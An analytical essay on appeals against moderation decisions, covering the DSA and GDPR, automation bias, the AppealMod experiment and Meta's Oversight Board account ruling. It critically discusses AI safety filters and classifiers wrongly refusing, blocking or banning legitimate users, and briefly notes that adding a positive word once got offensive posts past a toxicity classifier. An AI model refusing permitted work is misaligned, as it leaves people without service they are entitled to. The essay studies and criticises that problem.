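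The most important result is in the last row. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals in the control group and 9.5% in the treatment group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mostly removed appeals that would have failed anyway. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment was too small to establish it firmly. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a success rate 5.5 percentage points lower with the form to one 2.5 points higher. At the lower end, the form would have eliminated half of the successful appeals.

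#### Who gave up

To learn about the people who dropped out, the researchers also trained a simple program on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from the wording of a first message, whether moderators would grant it. In the treatment group, people whose appeals looked more promising were more likely to complete the form, with the odds rising by about 40% for each ten-point increase in the predicted chance of success.

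However, the program had learned what moderators tended to accept, and the moderators said in interviews that they favoured users who apologised or explained themselves at length. A high score may therefore reflect fluent English and a contrite tone as much as a good case. The researchers warn that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder, but they collected no demographic information to check this.

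Bad faith can't explain most of the dropouts either, at least if abusive language is the measure. Of the 311 people who abandoned their appeals, 259 had written a first message that the toxicity software did not flag. Some of them may have been polite but insincere, and others may have been busy, discouraged or unsure what to write. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) summarises a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, and some expected no reply.

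The form has a more serious weakness when the original decision was a false positive. A user who broke no rule can't truthfully describe "the rule you broke", and saying so may look like refusing to take responsibility. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them. In response, the researchers asked users to copy the reason from their ban message, and exempted those whose message didn't give one.

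A form could ask better questions by following Article 20(4), which requires a platform to reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the content was neither illegal nor against its terms, or that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". The form could begin by asking which of these the user wants to argue. The recruiter would say that the CVs broke no rule. Someone who had posted an insult could admit it and argue that a permanent ban was too harsh. Questions about future conduct would make sense only in the second case.

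Some friction is reasonable when volunteers do the reviewing and losing an appeal means losing the right to post pictures, but less so when a paying customer has lost access to work tools. Any company that uses such a form should have someone review a random sample of abandoned appeals to see how many good cases the form screens out. Atreja and colleagues didn't do this because their system hid abandoned appeals from the moderators.

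### Deadlines and repeated attempts

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The period starts on the day the platform informs the user of the decision, so a platform can't use up the time by delaying the notice. A long period protects people who are ill or who notice the decision late, but the platform has to keep the evidence for longer.

The rules may also change in the meantime. According to TSPA, platforms can judge an old case under the current policy, so they don't have to train reviewers on past versions. This works well when the policy has become more lenient. If it has become stricter, the platform should apply the earlier rule to any penalty on the account, because the stricter rule didn't exist when the user posted.

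Companies also decide how often a user may appeal. Khoros' *Moderation* gives the default as one appeal per message and says this is typically enough. OpenAI wrote to the recruiter that it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case", according to the forum post. Mails.ai allows each workspace ten appeals in 24 hours, but a sender who resubmits identical text in that time gets the stored result.

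Allowing a second appeal helps some wronged users but requires more reviews and leads to more wrongful restorations. Suppose that 1,000 people appeal, of whom 100 have good cases, and that reviewers wrongly reject 20% of good appeals and wrongly grant 5% of bad ones. After the first round, 20 people with good cases have lost. If everyone who lost appeals again and the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, 16 of those 20 will win. But the company will do 875 extra reviews and wrongly restore about 43 more posts or accounts.

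Whether to allow a second appeal depends on how much the user could lose. One appeal may be enough for a forum post. A second is easier to justify for an account that someone needs for work, and the company could limit the extra reviewing by requiring new information or a specific objection to the first answer. A different person should review the second appeal, since the first reviewer is likely to make the same mistake again.

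Khoros also has a setting that lets users appeal decisions made by AI but not those made by human moderators. A platform covered by Article 20 couldn't rely on this setting, because the right to complain applies whether a person or an AI made the decision.

### While the appeal is pending

In most of these procedures the penalty stays in place until someone decides the appeal, and Article 20 doesn't require platforms to suspend it. Leaving it in place protects other people if the decision was right, but a user with a good case suffers all the harm from the delay.

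OpenAI has an intermediate arrangement for GPTs, which it plans to retire from December 2026. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says that the creator may still be able to use a restricted GPT privately during the appeal but can't share or edit it. The creator can cancel the appeal to regain control. Because the GPT can't be edited during the appeal, the reviewer judges the same version that the system restricted. The creator must therefore choose between changing the GPT to satisfy the rule and arguing that it already does. Someone who needs to share it tomorrow will probably change it, even if the restriction was wrong.

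A provider can also limit access temporarily before any appeal. OpenAI tells cybersecurity developers that it may limit their access while it reviews their activity. The developers then wait for a review they didn't request. A wait of a few hours is reasonable, but a limit that lasts several weeks amounts to a suspension.

Few companies commit to a time frame. Article 20 requires "timely" handling and reversal "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Khoros leaves a blank in its confirmation email for each community to fill in its own timetable. A published estimate helps users plan, but the company then has to meet it. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding application, complains of still being locked out after 90 hours when they had heard that reactivation would take 24 to 72.

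A company could ask about deadlines on the appeal form and shorten the wait for the people it harms most. It could also block only the functions that caused concern. If OpenAI's concern about the recruiter's account really was cybersecurity, for example, it could have blocked that subject during the appeal and left the rest of ChatGPT available. A partial block wouldn't be safe when, for example, the company suspects that a thief controls the account.

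### From first look to reasoned answer

A company may reject an appeal without considering its merits because it arrived too late or because someone has already corrected the decision. TSPA also mentions appeals that a more severe penalty has made irrelevant. Rejecting an appeal for that reason is safe only if the more severe penalty is correct. Otherwise, an account ban could prevent the user from clearing the warning that led to it.

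The second review at Mails.ai has four possible results:

- "Overturned" clears the exact text for 24 hours, so the sender can send it.
- "Upheld" leaves the refusal in place.
- "Not appealable" means that a fixed rule blocked the message, for instance because of prohibited content, and there is no judgment to review.
- "Not blocked" means that the service never refused the text and that something else went wrong.

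The company doesn't say whether the second reviewer is software, but that seems likely, because other programs can request the review and the system stores the result for reuse. If so, the review takes little enough effort to offer for individual refusals, which the large AI companies don't let users appeal. Its value depends on whether the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. Labeling a decision "not appealable" at least saves the sender a pointless wait, though a fixed rule can also be wrong or catch a message it wasn't meant for.

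TSPA explains that human reviewers who see only what the original moderator saw will tend to be consistent with the first decision, but may also repeat its errors. Giving them the user's explanation and history takes more time and training. Without that context, a review is very unlikely to correct a false positive caused by missing context.

#### Escalation

A user whose appeal is rejected may be able to take it to someone further removed from the original decision. Lyons and colleagues use Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions, as a model for contesting decisions by algorithms. Under that law, the government agency usually reviews its own decision first. An external tribunal can then re-examine the facts, law and policy and make a new decision. A court can only review whether the process was lawful and, if it wasn't, send the case back.

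On social media, Meta's Oversight Board and the dispute settlement bodies under the DSA provide some outside review, but AI companies' own procedures often end inside the company. In *Account Deactivated*, another post on OpenAI's forum, rvarella describes losing an account on 5 June 2026, when other users were reporting wrongful suspensions, and receiving what appeared to be an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested on the forum that rvarella appeal again, and rvarella replied that the system didn't allow it. Support then said that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the outcome was unchanged and that the company could give no further information.

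People outside OpenAI can't tell from this exchange whether the ban was a mistake, but it does show that the support representative knew less about the appeal procedure than the user did. The user also said that people with thousands of followers had complained loudly enough to get help. TSPA confirms that platforms often recheck decisions that attract publicity, while private messages to employees rarely work. A proper escalation route would give people without an audience the same chance of a recheck.

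#### The answer

Article 20 requires platforms to send complainants a reasoned decision without undue delay and to tell them about out-of-court dispute settlement and other forms of redress. The "statement of reasons" that people can request under Australian law is a useful standard for what a reasoned decision should contain. According to Lyons and colleagues, it sets out the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

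Form letters make it hard to meet that standard. A conscientious reviewer can use a template, but if it includes no details of the case, the user can't tell whether a person read the appeal. The recruiter inferred that no one had, after recognising a sentence in OpenAI's rejection from other users' unrelated cases. Khoros lets communities include the original reason for rejection, the user's argument and the reviewer's notes in the email. A one-sentence note, such as "the CVs were not the reason for the ban", would be more informative to the recruiter than a page of policy.

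| | OpenAI (ban or warning) | Anthropic (ban) | Khoros (rejected post) | Mails.ai (refused message) | Minimum under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to file | Link in the notice, or public form | Form after login | Button on the post | Button beside the refusal, or through software | Electronic, free and easy to access |
| What the user supplies | Account details and context | Login and completed form | Category and reason | The same message | A complaint, with help to make it precise |
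| Limit | One user reports a final refusal of further appeals | None stated | One per message by default | Ten a day per workspace | At least six months to complain |
| Result of success | Reversal | None stated | Approval of the appeal | Exact text cleared for 24 hours | Reversal without undue delay |

### Remedies for a refusal, a block and a ban

The natural remedy for a wrong refusal is the answer the user wanted. Mails.ai can provide the equivalent because the message already exists and only has to be sent. An AI company could clear one exact prompt, but the model might word its answer differently the second time, and a classifier that checks outputs might block it again. For the remedy to work, the company would have to clear the request at every layer or have a reviewer check the new answer before releasing it.

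A successful appeal also clears only the item appealed, so a business that sends a similar newsletter every week would have to appeal each new version to Mails.ai. Someone whose work regularly triggers a filter therefore needs an exemption, which verified access programmes provide. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, it told people whose accounts it had rerouted to a weaker model to verify their identity to regain access. It acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

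A user can also be denied an exemption with no way to appeal. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a user who couldn't pass OpenAI's identity check says the support team replied that it "can't override the result". Approved users of Anthropic's programme have a better option, a form for reporting suspected false positives. Anthropic says that staff will review the specific block and that the feedback helps refine its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to unblock the work.

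After a wrongful ban, the company has to restore the account, and restoring the login may not be enough. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. It restored access in bulk, then worked through the effects on subscriptions and credits. The incident lasted almost 17 hours, according to *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from the outage tracker Pingoru. A full remedy should also erase the mistaken violation from the account's history, or the user will be closer to another ban.

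Companies usually handle refunds separately from appeals. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat reports that a request for a refund of unused credits went to a billing specialist while the appeal continued. This separation makes some sense, because a customer may deserve a refund of unused credits even if the ban was right. After a successful appeal, though, the company should refund any charges for wrongly blocked requests and for the days without service, and the user should not have to file again.

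Lost earnings are harder to compensate than subscription fees. A freelance programmer who misses a deadline because of a wrongful ban may lose far more than the fee, but the company can't easily check the amount or whether the ban caused the loss. Article 20 requires companies to reverse wrongful decisions but doesn't mention payment. Automatic compensation for every claimed loss would invite fraud and could push companies to reject more appeals. A fixed credit for each day of wrongful suspension would be easier to administer and would give the company a reason to decide quickly.

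### Correcting the system

A successful appeal fixes one case, but the rule or classifier that caused the error may still affect others. Mails.ai therefore asks customers to send a separate email if the service keeps refusing a whole class of legitimate messages. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises developers who build on Claude to log blocked requests, look for patterns in the false positives and report wrong blocks to its support team.

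Appeals miss some systematic faults. Lyons and colleagues note that reviews of individual decisions may not expose a bias built into an algorithm, and they suggest third-party audits for that purpose. For example, a user appealing a blocked question about Arabic poetry can't tell from her own case whether the filter blocks questions in Arabic twice as often as the same questions in English.

When a company finds a common cause, it should look for everyone affected, including people who never appealed. According to TSPA, platforms rarely recheck old decisions after changing a policy because there would be too many. A technical error is more manageable if the company can identify the affected accounts, as OpenAI's bulk restoration shows.

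Appeals rejected before a company fixes a moderation error may need another review. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company might have processed one user's appeal before introducing its wider fix. The representative said that any account still suspended probably needed an individual review, and asked the user to open a support ticket. OpenAI could instead have reopened every appeal it rejected between the start of the error and the fix, since its reviewers may have relied on the same faulty information that caused the suspensions.

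## What counts as human review

A company can truthfully say that a person took part in an appeal even if that person only clicked "confirm". Human review is worth something to the user only if the reviewer has a realistic chance of finding and correcting a mistake. That requires five conditions:

1. The reviewer sees the material behind the decision and enough context to understand it.
2. The reviewer hears the user's reasons for contesting it.
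3. The reviewer has enough time for the case.
4. The reviewer can reverse the decision.
5. The reviewer makes an independent judgment and doesn't merely confirm the machine's answer.

### Reviewers who fall short

Suppose a reviewer's screen shows only a category, "cyber abuse", and a score of 0.93. Checking that 0.93 is above the threshold would only repeat what the software has already done. To review the ban on the recruiter who pasted job applicants' CVs into ChatGPT, she would need to see the CVs and what the recruiter asked ChatGPT to do with them.

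Reviewers may need background knowledge as well as the full material. In May 2023 a politician in Pakistan's parliament called for the "hanging" of public officials, himself included, and a news outlet shared a video of it on Facebook. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers could watch it, but judging it also required some knowledge of Pakistani politics, and they reached opposite conclusions. Policy and subject specialists then determined that the video broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed in 2024.

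With an AI assistant, the context is often a private conversation. Someone who appeals a blocked question about her own illness may not want a stranger to read the rest of the chat. The company could let her choose which messages the reviewer may open, but if she chooses too few, she might leave out the one that would have cleared her.

Some important facts don't appear in the material under review. If a thief takes over an account and posts scams, a reviewer who looks only at the posts will see scams and uphold the ban. Only the owner can explain that she had lost control of the account. A user who leaves the explanation blank has still had a fair chance to give one if the form had room for it and the reviewer would have read it.

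The time a human review needs varies too much to set a fixed minimum. A reviewer can recognise an unambiguous racial slur in seconds, but might need an hour for an account with a dozen disputed violations. A reviewer who must close 600 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 48 seconds for each. That is workable only if most cases are easy and the reviewer can spend far longer on the others without missing a target.

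A support agent who can only pass on messages, or who can't override a failed identity check, doesn't meet the fourth condition. A reviewer who can uphold a ban alone but needs a manager's approval to lift it also fails, though less obviously. She formally has the power to reverse the decision, but when she is busy she will tend to uphold the ban because that takes one click.

### Automation bias

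The last condition is the hardest to check because a good reviewer will often agree with an accurate classifier. If the classifier is right in 95% of the cases that reach her, she should agree with it about 95% of the time. A better test than the agreement rate is whether she would have decided differently about the same material if the classifier had produced the opposite result, since that would mean the classifier's result determined her decision.

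Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, 59% of responses were correct, compared with 97% among students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

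Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
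| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An appeal reviewer who relied on the classifier as much as the inexperienced radiologists relied on their AI would correct only about one wrongful ban in five. The comparison is loose, because radiologists choose among several categories and don't hear from patients who dispute the AI's result. A user's explanation may make reviewers more sceptical of the classifier, but moderators usually have less training than radiologists and much less time per case.

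A company can reduce a reviewer's bias toward the classifier's verdict by hiding that verdict until she has recorded her own. In a long conversation, she may then overlook the passage that caused the flag, so the software could highlight it without showing the score or category. The company can also mix in test cases where it knows the classifier was wrong and count how many each reviewer catches. The results would be better evidence of careful review than a statement that "our team reviewed your appeal".

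### What EU law requires

Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, platforms must have suitably qualified staff supervise their decisions on complaints, and must not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The DSA does let software make the original moderation decision alone, as long as the platform tells the user about the automation.

Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. If a company relies on the exception for contracts or explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies instead on a law that authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards, and the list in Article 22(3) doesn't apply directly.

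| | DSA Article 20(6) | GDPR Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Online platforms | Any service that handles personal data |
| How serious the decision must be | A removed post is enough | Legal or similarly significant effects |
| Role of the person | Supervises complaint decisions | Intervenes at the user's request |
| If a person made the original decision | Still applies | Doesn't apply |

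Whether a person "made" a decision matters a great deal under the GDPR. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) defines an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement" and links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the overlap between the two laws in draft guidelines in September 2025. Under the draft, a decision to remove content is still solely automated if nobody takes part, if the human involvement isn't meaningful, or if the person "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. The draft cites earlier guidance from EU regulators that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision".

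The phrase "draws strongly" comes from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied strongly on it. Applied to moderation, this means a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who almost always follows the classifier.

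The judgment doesn't settle how much reliance is too much. A reviewer who reads the conversation, considers the score and agrees with it may be doing her job properly. Asking what she would have done if the machine had given the opposite answer would be a sensible way to draw the line, but neither the court nor the draft adopts that test.

The EDPB also treated the DSA's procedure for reporting illegal content as authorising automated decisions and providing safeguards. It welcomed the staffing requirement in Article 20(6) and added that a DSA complaint doesn't replace a person's rights under the GDPR. A user who loses an account through a solely automated decision may therefore be able to use both laws.

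The EDPB (2026) reports that companies and business associations sent more than half of the 33 contributions to its consultation on the guidelines, and that they focused strongly on practical matters such as Article 22. The final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), followed on 17 September 2026. Guidelines show how regulators intend to apply the law, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

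### Whether a supervised AI is enough

The DSA doesn't specify what qualified staff must do when they "supervise" a complaint decision. Other EU laws are more explicit. The Copyright Directive says that decisions to remove or block uploaded works "shall be subject to human review". The legislators could have used the same words in the DSA, so their choice of "supervision" suggests they wanted to give platforms more freedom.

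Suppose an AI system decides all 10,000 complaints a platform receives each day, and ten trained employees examine a random sample of 500 and correct any faults they find. The staff supervise the system, but no person has looked at the other 9,500 decisions, and it is hard to see how those are "not solely" automated.

Now suppose the AI drafts every decision and the same ten employees approve them all. Each employee has 1,000 cases in eight hours, or about 29 seconds per case. This arrangement fits the wording of Article 20(6) better because a person takes part in every decision, but the employees may do little more than confirm the drafts. Users might get more accurate results from the first arrangement, in which the staff have time to discover problems, such as the system misreading Arabic satire, and get them fixed.

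Griffin and Stallman (2024) argue that Article 20(6) should lead to systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who can improve the software, instead of a large force of people checking individual posts. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it doesn't fully address the concern of a user whose own complaint nobody read.

A combination of AI and human review would fit the text better. The AI could grant appeals it assesses as valid, since users who win rarely need a human reviewer, and send every proposed rejection to someone with time to read it. The platform would still have to check a sample of the granted appeals, because restoring a violent threat can harm someone else. On the strictest reading, even granted appeals would need some human involvement, and it is unclear whether sampling would be enough.

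### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on the permanent closure of an account. Its charter doesn't allow users to appeal the loss of an account, so Meta referred the case to the Board as a pilot.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta closed in 2025. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third called her a sexual slur and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta also referred two posts that didn't involve her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The other showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, claimed they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

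Meta removed those last two posts soon after they appeared. It acted on the posts about the journalist only after she complained to employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the post with the sexual slur and added a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards penalties. It identified the bullseye posts as threats and closed the account only after the second escalation.

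The account was already close to the number of strikes that would have closed it automatically. Meta had restricted it ten times in the previous year, including seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, so he could still post.

The Board upheld the ban. It found the threats credible, saw no sign that they were figurative, and concluded that closing the account was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist. It also found that Meta was right to remove the other three posts.

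Human review failed in this case when people at Meta examined a complaint about the account and missed two threats to shoot someone. The Board suggests that a lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta failed to act sooner. But it also warns that overly prescriptive instructions can produce a "robotic analysis" in which reviewers miss signs of danger. A person who mechanically follows a checklist may handle an unusual case no better than the software.

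The Board also criticised Meta's treatment of the account holder, who might have had more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and change his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. The Board noted that Meta had no penalty for the most serious violations between the ordinary strike system and permanent closure. A reviewer in such a system may be able to reverse a ban but not replace it with a lighter penalty, such as a six-month suspension.

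#### The comments and the principles

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from people who had lost accounts and didn't understand why, or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal, or that their appeal was rejected within moments.

The Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal. People with a grievance are much more likely to write in than people whose appeal succeeded, so we can't tell from the comments how often appeals to Meta fail. But an almost instant rejection is good evidence that nobody read the appeal.

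In response, the Board set out principles for Meta and other companies. On appeals, it says users should be able to give written reasons and should keep access to the company's explanation of the ban. It also says companies should explore labels that link an appeal to an exception in the rules, such as "it's satire". The Board doesn't consider an appeal effective if the company reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. It says companies should prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation can close an account.

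This is weaker than a right to human review. The Board wants companies to use advances in AI to make reviews more accurate, and it would apparently accept review by a different system that considers the user's written reasons, at least in clear cases. The Board doesn't define an edge case, and deciding when an appeal must reach a person is a separate problem.

The Oversight Board's summary of its ruling, *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, presents these points as principles to "guide" companies. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta, though it expects to make some in later account cases. The facts also give little direct support to the principles on appeals, because people at Meta decided to close this account, the decision was right, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. The principles rest mainly on the comments and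 on the sound argument that repeating a process with the same inputs is unlikely to expose its errors.

### Meta's automated appeals

Similar complaints reached the press a month later. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. In March 2026 Meta had announced that AI would play a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals. Some months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work.

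Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, learned in March that Meta had marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. The accounts had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. A reviewer who saw only the offending material would probably have upheld the ban, but one with access to the login history and her explanation would have had a good chance of discovering the break-in.

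According to Constantin, more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many people were banned by mistake.

Meta disputes that its AI is worse than people. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are weak evidence of how accurate the new system is.

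The 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions Meta compared and who judged them to be mistakes. It could hold on average but not for satire or hacked accounts. It is also relative, so if people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 87.

A system that makes better first decisions isn't necessarily better at reviewing them. Suppose the AI closes 1,000 accounts, 87 of them wrongly. All 87 of those users appeal, and so do 200 of the others. A human reviewer who errs in 10% of cases, independently of the AI, would restore about 78 of the 87 accounts and about 20 that should have stayed closed. The same AI with the same inputs would probably restore none. The human reviewer is slightly less accurate than the AI but much more useful here, because she makes different mistakes. A second AI could do the same job if its mistakes were sufficiently different.

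In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that people who appealed on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain their reasons or submit evidence. In November 2026 it made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta must add a text box and let users attach up to three files. It has four months to make the changes.

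This would have helped Rodney, who could have attached evidence of the break-in. It also fits the Board's principle on written reasons, although the Commission's findings came months before the Board's decision. The reported changes affect what users can submit, not whether a person reads it. Users would be no better off if software ignored what they wrote in the text box, but software that processed it properly might correct many errors without a human reviewer.

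### The right to a human decision

People who support a right to a human decision argue that a person can notice a case the rule's writers didn't foresee and make an exception. They also argue that a person can listen to the user and give reasons, which shows respect even if the answer is no. Their third argument is that a person takes responsibility for the decision, so there is someone to question if it was careless.

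The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines decide without proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and the wider harms of automation to society. He concludes that none of these justifies such a right. People also make biased and inconsistent decisions and may be unable to explain them accurately. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, roughly a right to a properly tested and corrected machine.

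Speed strengthens his objection. A freelance programmer with a deadline might be better off with an accurate machine's answer in five minutes than with a careful person's answer in three weeks. Consistency matters too, as the two reviewers of the Pakistani video showed. Each human review also costs money that the company could spend on improving the system for everybody.

However, Huq writes mainly about government decisions, and his proposal depends on someone being able to check the machine. A court can demand evidence about sentencing software, but Instagram users have only a spokesman's figure of 13%. Until outsiders can test such claims, a banned user can do little to enforce a right to a well-checked machine. A right to a human reviewer at least gives her another chance with someone who may not repeat the machine's mistake.

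The argument about exceptions is also stronger for appeals than for first decisions. Most moderation decisions are routine, and a well-tested classifier may handle them better than a tired employee. Cases where users have something new to say are less routine. Software can read a user's explanation, but it may lack the authority to decide that the rule produces an absurd result in her case. A company could give it that authority, although few companies would want an AI to make exceptions to a rule about weapons.

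Huq therefore has the better argument about blocked messages, because a second, different system that reads the user's reasons would help more people than a queue for a human reviewer. The case for a human decision is much stronger when a permanent ban ends someone's business, since the extra cost of a reviewer is small compared with the harm of an uncorrected mistake.

### Which reviews people find fair

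Surveys and experiments suggest that most people would rather have a human reviewer. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and other researchers repeatedly asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, which differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, they rated human review with participation as the fairest process. They thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome and of having someone understand their situation, and also mentioned dignity.

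The kind of reviewer also affects how legitimate people consider the process. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision had a larger effect than who had supposedly made it.

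Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None of them made users see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than one with no appeal. Participants often objected to the rules themselves or to the use of automation, which an appeal about one post can't change.

These studies measure what people think of an appeals process, mostly in hypothetical cases, not whether the process corrects mistakes. A company could probably make its appeals seem fairer by having a friendly employee sign every letter, even if that employee upheld every ban. Users would be no better off and might be less likely to seek help elsewhere.

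## What should trigger human review

A review trigger is a stated condition that sends a case to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says "Our team may review flagged content", which isn't a trigger because it doesn't specify when a person will look. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an OpenAI post about violence published the week before, describes a firmer routine in which trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. A student whose question about venom triggers a biology filter can't know which description applies to her case.

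Companies can choose from at least eight triggers, and each misses errors that another would catch.

| Trigger | A person reviews the case when | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user asks | Those the user can recognise | Those affecting people who don't notice or give up |
| Severe penalty | The penalty is permanent or very costly | The most harmful | Small ones that add up |
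| Uncertain score | The score is near the threshold | Close calls | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Two models give different results | Those only one model makes | Those both models make |
| New context | The user supplies a relevant fact | Those due to missing information | Misreadings of information the system already had |
| Policy gap | No rule fits, or the rule gives an absurd result | Those in the rule | Wrong applications of a clear rule |
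| Cluster | Many similar appeals arrive together | Faults that affect many people | Isolated ones |
| Random sample | Chance selects it | Any kind | Most individual ones |

### What the user brings

A user's request can trigger human review even when the software shows no sign of a mistake. The recruiter who lost an account after pasting in job applicants' CVs could tell something had gone wrong, whatever score the classifier had given. EU law already treats a request as a trigger, through Article 20 of the DSA and, where it applies, Article 22(3) of the GDPR. But a request is weak evidence of an error, because people who broke the rules appeal too. In the AppealMod experiment, Reddit moderators granted about 11% of ordinary appeals.

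A new fact is stronger evidence and gives the reviewer something to check. Deciding what counts is hard, because requiring proof would turn away people who have none, and without that requirement anyone can write "it was for a novel". A workable test is whether the fact, if true, would change the outcome. Software could apply that test to every appeal and leave a person to judge whether the fact is true. Some users would learn which claims get them a reviewer, but they would still have to convince the reviewer. The test also doesn't help people who don't know which fact matters, such as the recruiter, who could explain the CVs only after guessing that they had caused the ban.

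### Penalties that grow

A company can apply a severity trigger without estimating whether the decision is wrong. Review should come before the penalty takes effect if possible, because restoring an account can't undo a deadline the user missed while locked out.

Small penalties can add up to a severe one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that repeated endings could lead to a temporary suspension, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. A crime novelist might have her account suspended after three mistaken endings, none of which would justify human review on its own. A reviewer who only counted the endings would miss the mistakes, so the suspension has to trigger a review of the earlier decisions as well.

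The length of a penalty can be a poor guide to its severity. In November OpenAI said it would suspend accounts for 24 hours when users try to generate child sexual abuse material, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. OpenAI permanently bans users who do so repeatedly. A mistaken suspension might end before a reviewer reached it, but the user would still be closer to a permanent ban and have a false accusation of a grave crime on the account.

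### Scores and confident mistakes

A score near the threshold marks a close call, so platforms often use two thresholds, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Reviewing only decisions with scores near the threshold misses confident mistakes, which are wrong decisions with scores far from it. These can happen when a harmless item closely resembles the violations in the classifier's training data. A security specialist's CV and a message from someone planning a break-in may share most of their technical vocabulary. Single words can also have too much influence. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that adding a positive word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to get it past Perspective API, a toxicity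 detector. If a friendly word can lower a score that much, a hostile-sounding one can presumably raise the score of a harmless post.

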